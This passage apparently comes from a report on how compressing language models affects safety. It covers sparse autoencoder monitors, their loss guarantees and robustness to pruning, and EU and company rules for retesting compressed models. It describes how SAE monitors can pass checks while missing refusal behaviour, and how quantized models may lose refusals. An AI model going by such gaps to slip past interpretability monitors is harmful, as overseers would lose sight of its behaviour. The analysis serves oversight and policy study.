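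The guarantee assumes that the model and SAE stay fixed and that the test texts are independent random draws from the same source as the new text. The loss must also have an upper limit, because a single token with a probability near zero could otherwise make it very large. The method therefore averages the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, tested on 10,000 sequences of web text, the four terms are

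6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.749 = 7.919 bits.

An SAE passes if the total is below the loss from guessing uniformly, which is 16.97 bits for this model. This threshold is so low that the SAE at layer 20 passed with 12.6 bits, even though the spliced model's top prediction matched the original's at only 36 percent of positions. The guarantee is meant to test the SAE, and it is an indirect way to learn about the original model, whose loss one can bound at about 5.3 bits without any SAE. Because the guarantee concerns average loss on web text, an SAE could pass while leaving out whatever produces refusals.

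Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) similarly point out in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that an SAE can have an ordinary overall score of 0.99 while 5 percent of its features behave incorrectly, as long as the others compensate. They recommend also checking whether features respond to the right inputs, whether removing a feature has the intended effect on the model, and whether the removal leaves other concepts unaffected.

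Gupte and colleagues mainly ask whether an SAE trained on a model still works after that model is pruned. This matters to anyone who monitors a model with an SAE and then releases a compressed copy. SAEs worked better after pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT than after magnitude pruning, and middle layers were the most sensitive. The researchers also prove an upper bound on the added reconstruction error. The bound depends on the average squared change in the layer's output, which is the same quantity SparseGPT tries to minimize. This justifies using a local objective, at least for preserving an existing SAE.

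### What the rules require after a model changes

The most detailed retesting rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. It doesn't name quantization, pruning or distillation, but its definition of a model can cover several versions, including those in wide use.

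Companies that sign the code agree to update their risk report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has seriously undermined their case for the model's safety. A material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies is one example. If the company made the change deliberately and plans to release the result, it must finish a full risk assessment before the release. A quantized version that refuses far fewer harmful requests could well count as such a change, but the company might not know unless it had already tested refusals.

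The code also reduces some requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one, apart from negligible differences, on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities. Compressed models will often meet this condition because compression makes them slightly less capable, but lower scores are no evidence that they still refuse harmful requests. The company must also know of no difference in behavior or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. Given the results for 4-bit models described earlier, a company would find it hard to argue that a loss of refusals was unforeseeable.

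The 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model and deals with later versions separately. How a quantized copy is assessed may therefore depend largely on whether Google considers it a new version. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, findings at any stage of development can prompt a review that involves senior decision-makers.

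People other than the original developer often make the compressed version. Nikolić and colleagues note that the community has published hundreds of quantized versions of Qwen3.6 35B alone, using different calibration methods and varying widely in quality. The EU code's commitments apply to the companies that sign it, so people who download one of these versions may have to test it themselves.
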